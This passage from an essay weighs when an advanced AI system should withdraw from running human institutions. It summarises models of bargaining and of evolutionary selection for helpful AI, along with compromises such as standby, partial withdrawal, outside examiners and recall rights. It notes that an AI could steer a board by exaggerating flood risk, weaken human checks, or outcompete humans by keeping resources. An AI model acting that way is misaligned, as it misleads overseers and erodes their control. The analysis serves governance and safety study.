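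The model can exaggerate the danger. Mohseni's claim that AI would eventually need to be almost perfectly aligned assumes that the AI will always want more resources, but an AI with modest goals could leave people alone. The model may also understate the danger, because most of its results treat humanity as a single bargainer, and people who disagree may bargain worse than it predicts.

Lo and Zhao ask whether helpful AI would spread over many generations of models. AI systems of the same family share software and data centres, so one failure can disable many of them at once. If people repair the helpful ones first, being helpful works like insurance. When people can identify the helpful systems perfectly, the share of helpful behaviour that natural selection favours is

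*p* / *c* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

where *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, *c* is the fraction of growth that helping costs, and *h* is the AI's ability to repair itself compared with the repairs that people provide. (The share can't fall below 0 or exceed 1.) With *p* at 5% and *c* at 10%, half of the AI's behaviour is helpful if it can't repair itself at all. The share falls to 31% when *h* is 0.2 and to zero when *h* reaches about 0.53, so AI can stop being helpful well before it can repair itself as well as people can.

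An appendix applies the same reasoning to people. Keeping the ability to manage without AI slows people's growth every year, by 30% in Lo and Zhao's example, but helps only when AI fails. If AI fails in 6% of human generations, selection favours keeping the ability only 20% of the time (6% divided by 30%). People would need to keep it 40% of the time to have enough control for obedient AI to outgrow selfish AI. A more reliable system therefore leaves people less able to control it. Asking a system to plan for its own breakdown has the same weakness.

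Lo and Zhao present these numbers as conditions, not forecasts. They tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values, and only 2.4% produced enough helpful behaviour to meet the model's requirement for human survival. Nobody knows which values are realistic. Human generations take decades, so laws, wages and habits affect whether people keep their skills long before natural selection does. A government could, for example, pay some people to stay in practice.

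Both models suggest that people are better off when AI depends on them, and that this protection fades as AI becomes independent. In Mohseni's model, people also get a worse deal the more they stand to lose if cooperation ends, so System B's lessons would be worth having even if System B never left.

Neither model includes a system that leaves on purpose, but both suggest that such a system would fare badly. If AI systems that keep more resources spread faster, those that give up their resources will become rare. Withdrawal would then need outside protection, such as a law that applied to every supplier.

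### Standing by, leaving in part and coming back

The most obvious compromise is for the system to stand by and intervene only in an emergency. This reduces the harm of leaving too early. If L falls from 9 to 2, the threshold falls from 90% to 67%, and people can start governing themselves sooner. Mill considered a human version, a good despot who holds power in reserve and lets people run most of their own affairs. He thought this would remove many of the evils of despotism, but saw trouble once the people wanted something the despot opposed. The despot would then have to either give way, which would make him a constitutional monarch, or refuse and remain a despot. Standby is therefore acceptable only if people decide what counts as an emergency. If some dangers would move too fast for people to decide in time, they should agree on a list of those dangers beforehand.

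The system could also withdraw from some kinds of work and not others. The board might give different answers for different jobs:

| Job | Cost of leaving too early (L) | Cost of staying too long (D) | Leave when readiness is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the water is for | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Setting the gates on ordinary days | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Warning of floods | 99 | 1 | 99% |

Under these numbers, the system would stop making the board's choices almost at once and keep watching for floods more or less forever. This is the most promising compromise because it addresses both the objections to leaving, which are mostly about losing help, and the objections to staying, which are mostly about the system's power. The boundary between the two roles would need protecting, because a system that writes every flood warning can steer the board's choices by exaggerating the risk. Rost also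 expects constant pressure to give more work to a system that does everything better than people, but thinks good institutions could limit its scope.

An outside examiner could deal with the conflict of interest that spoiled the mandates. The examiner would have to test the engineers directly, instead of reading the supplier's annual report, and would need an income that didn't depend on the result. The examiner should estimate the probability that people are ready, but the people affected should decide how bad each mistake would be. That group should include those with the most to lose and the least influence, such as the families downstream.

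This would work for a dam, but less well for a superintelligence. Courts, auditors and voters normally provide separate checks on a powerful institution. Rost argues that these checks all depend on people being able to understand what the institution is doing, so a superintelligence could weaken them all at once. An examiner who used AI to follow the system's reasoning would need a different AI. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the group of AI systems they monitor.

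Finally, people could have the right to call the system back. If it returns only when called, the decision stays with them, which answers most of Pettit's worry as long as they can also send it away again. They would have to secure both rights early. Mohseni points out that a promise from a party whose power is growing is worth most when the other side can still refuse to go on, and the engineers will be best placed to refuse while they can still run the gates.

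Recall also has drawbacks. Somebody has to keep the system in working order while it is away, and engineers who know they can call it may stop practising. If the board called it back every spring, it would not really have left. The board could reduce this risk by making each recall expire automatically when the flood ends, so that anyone who wanted the system to stay longer would have to make the case again.
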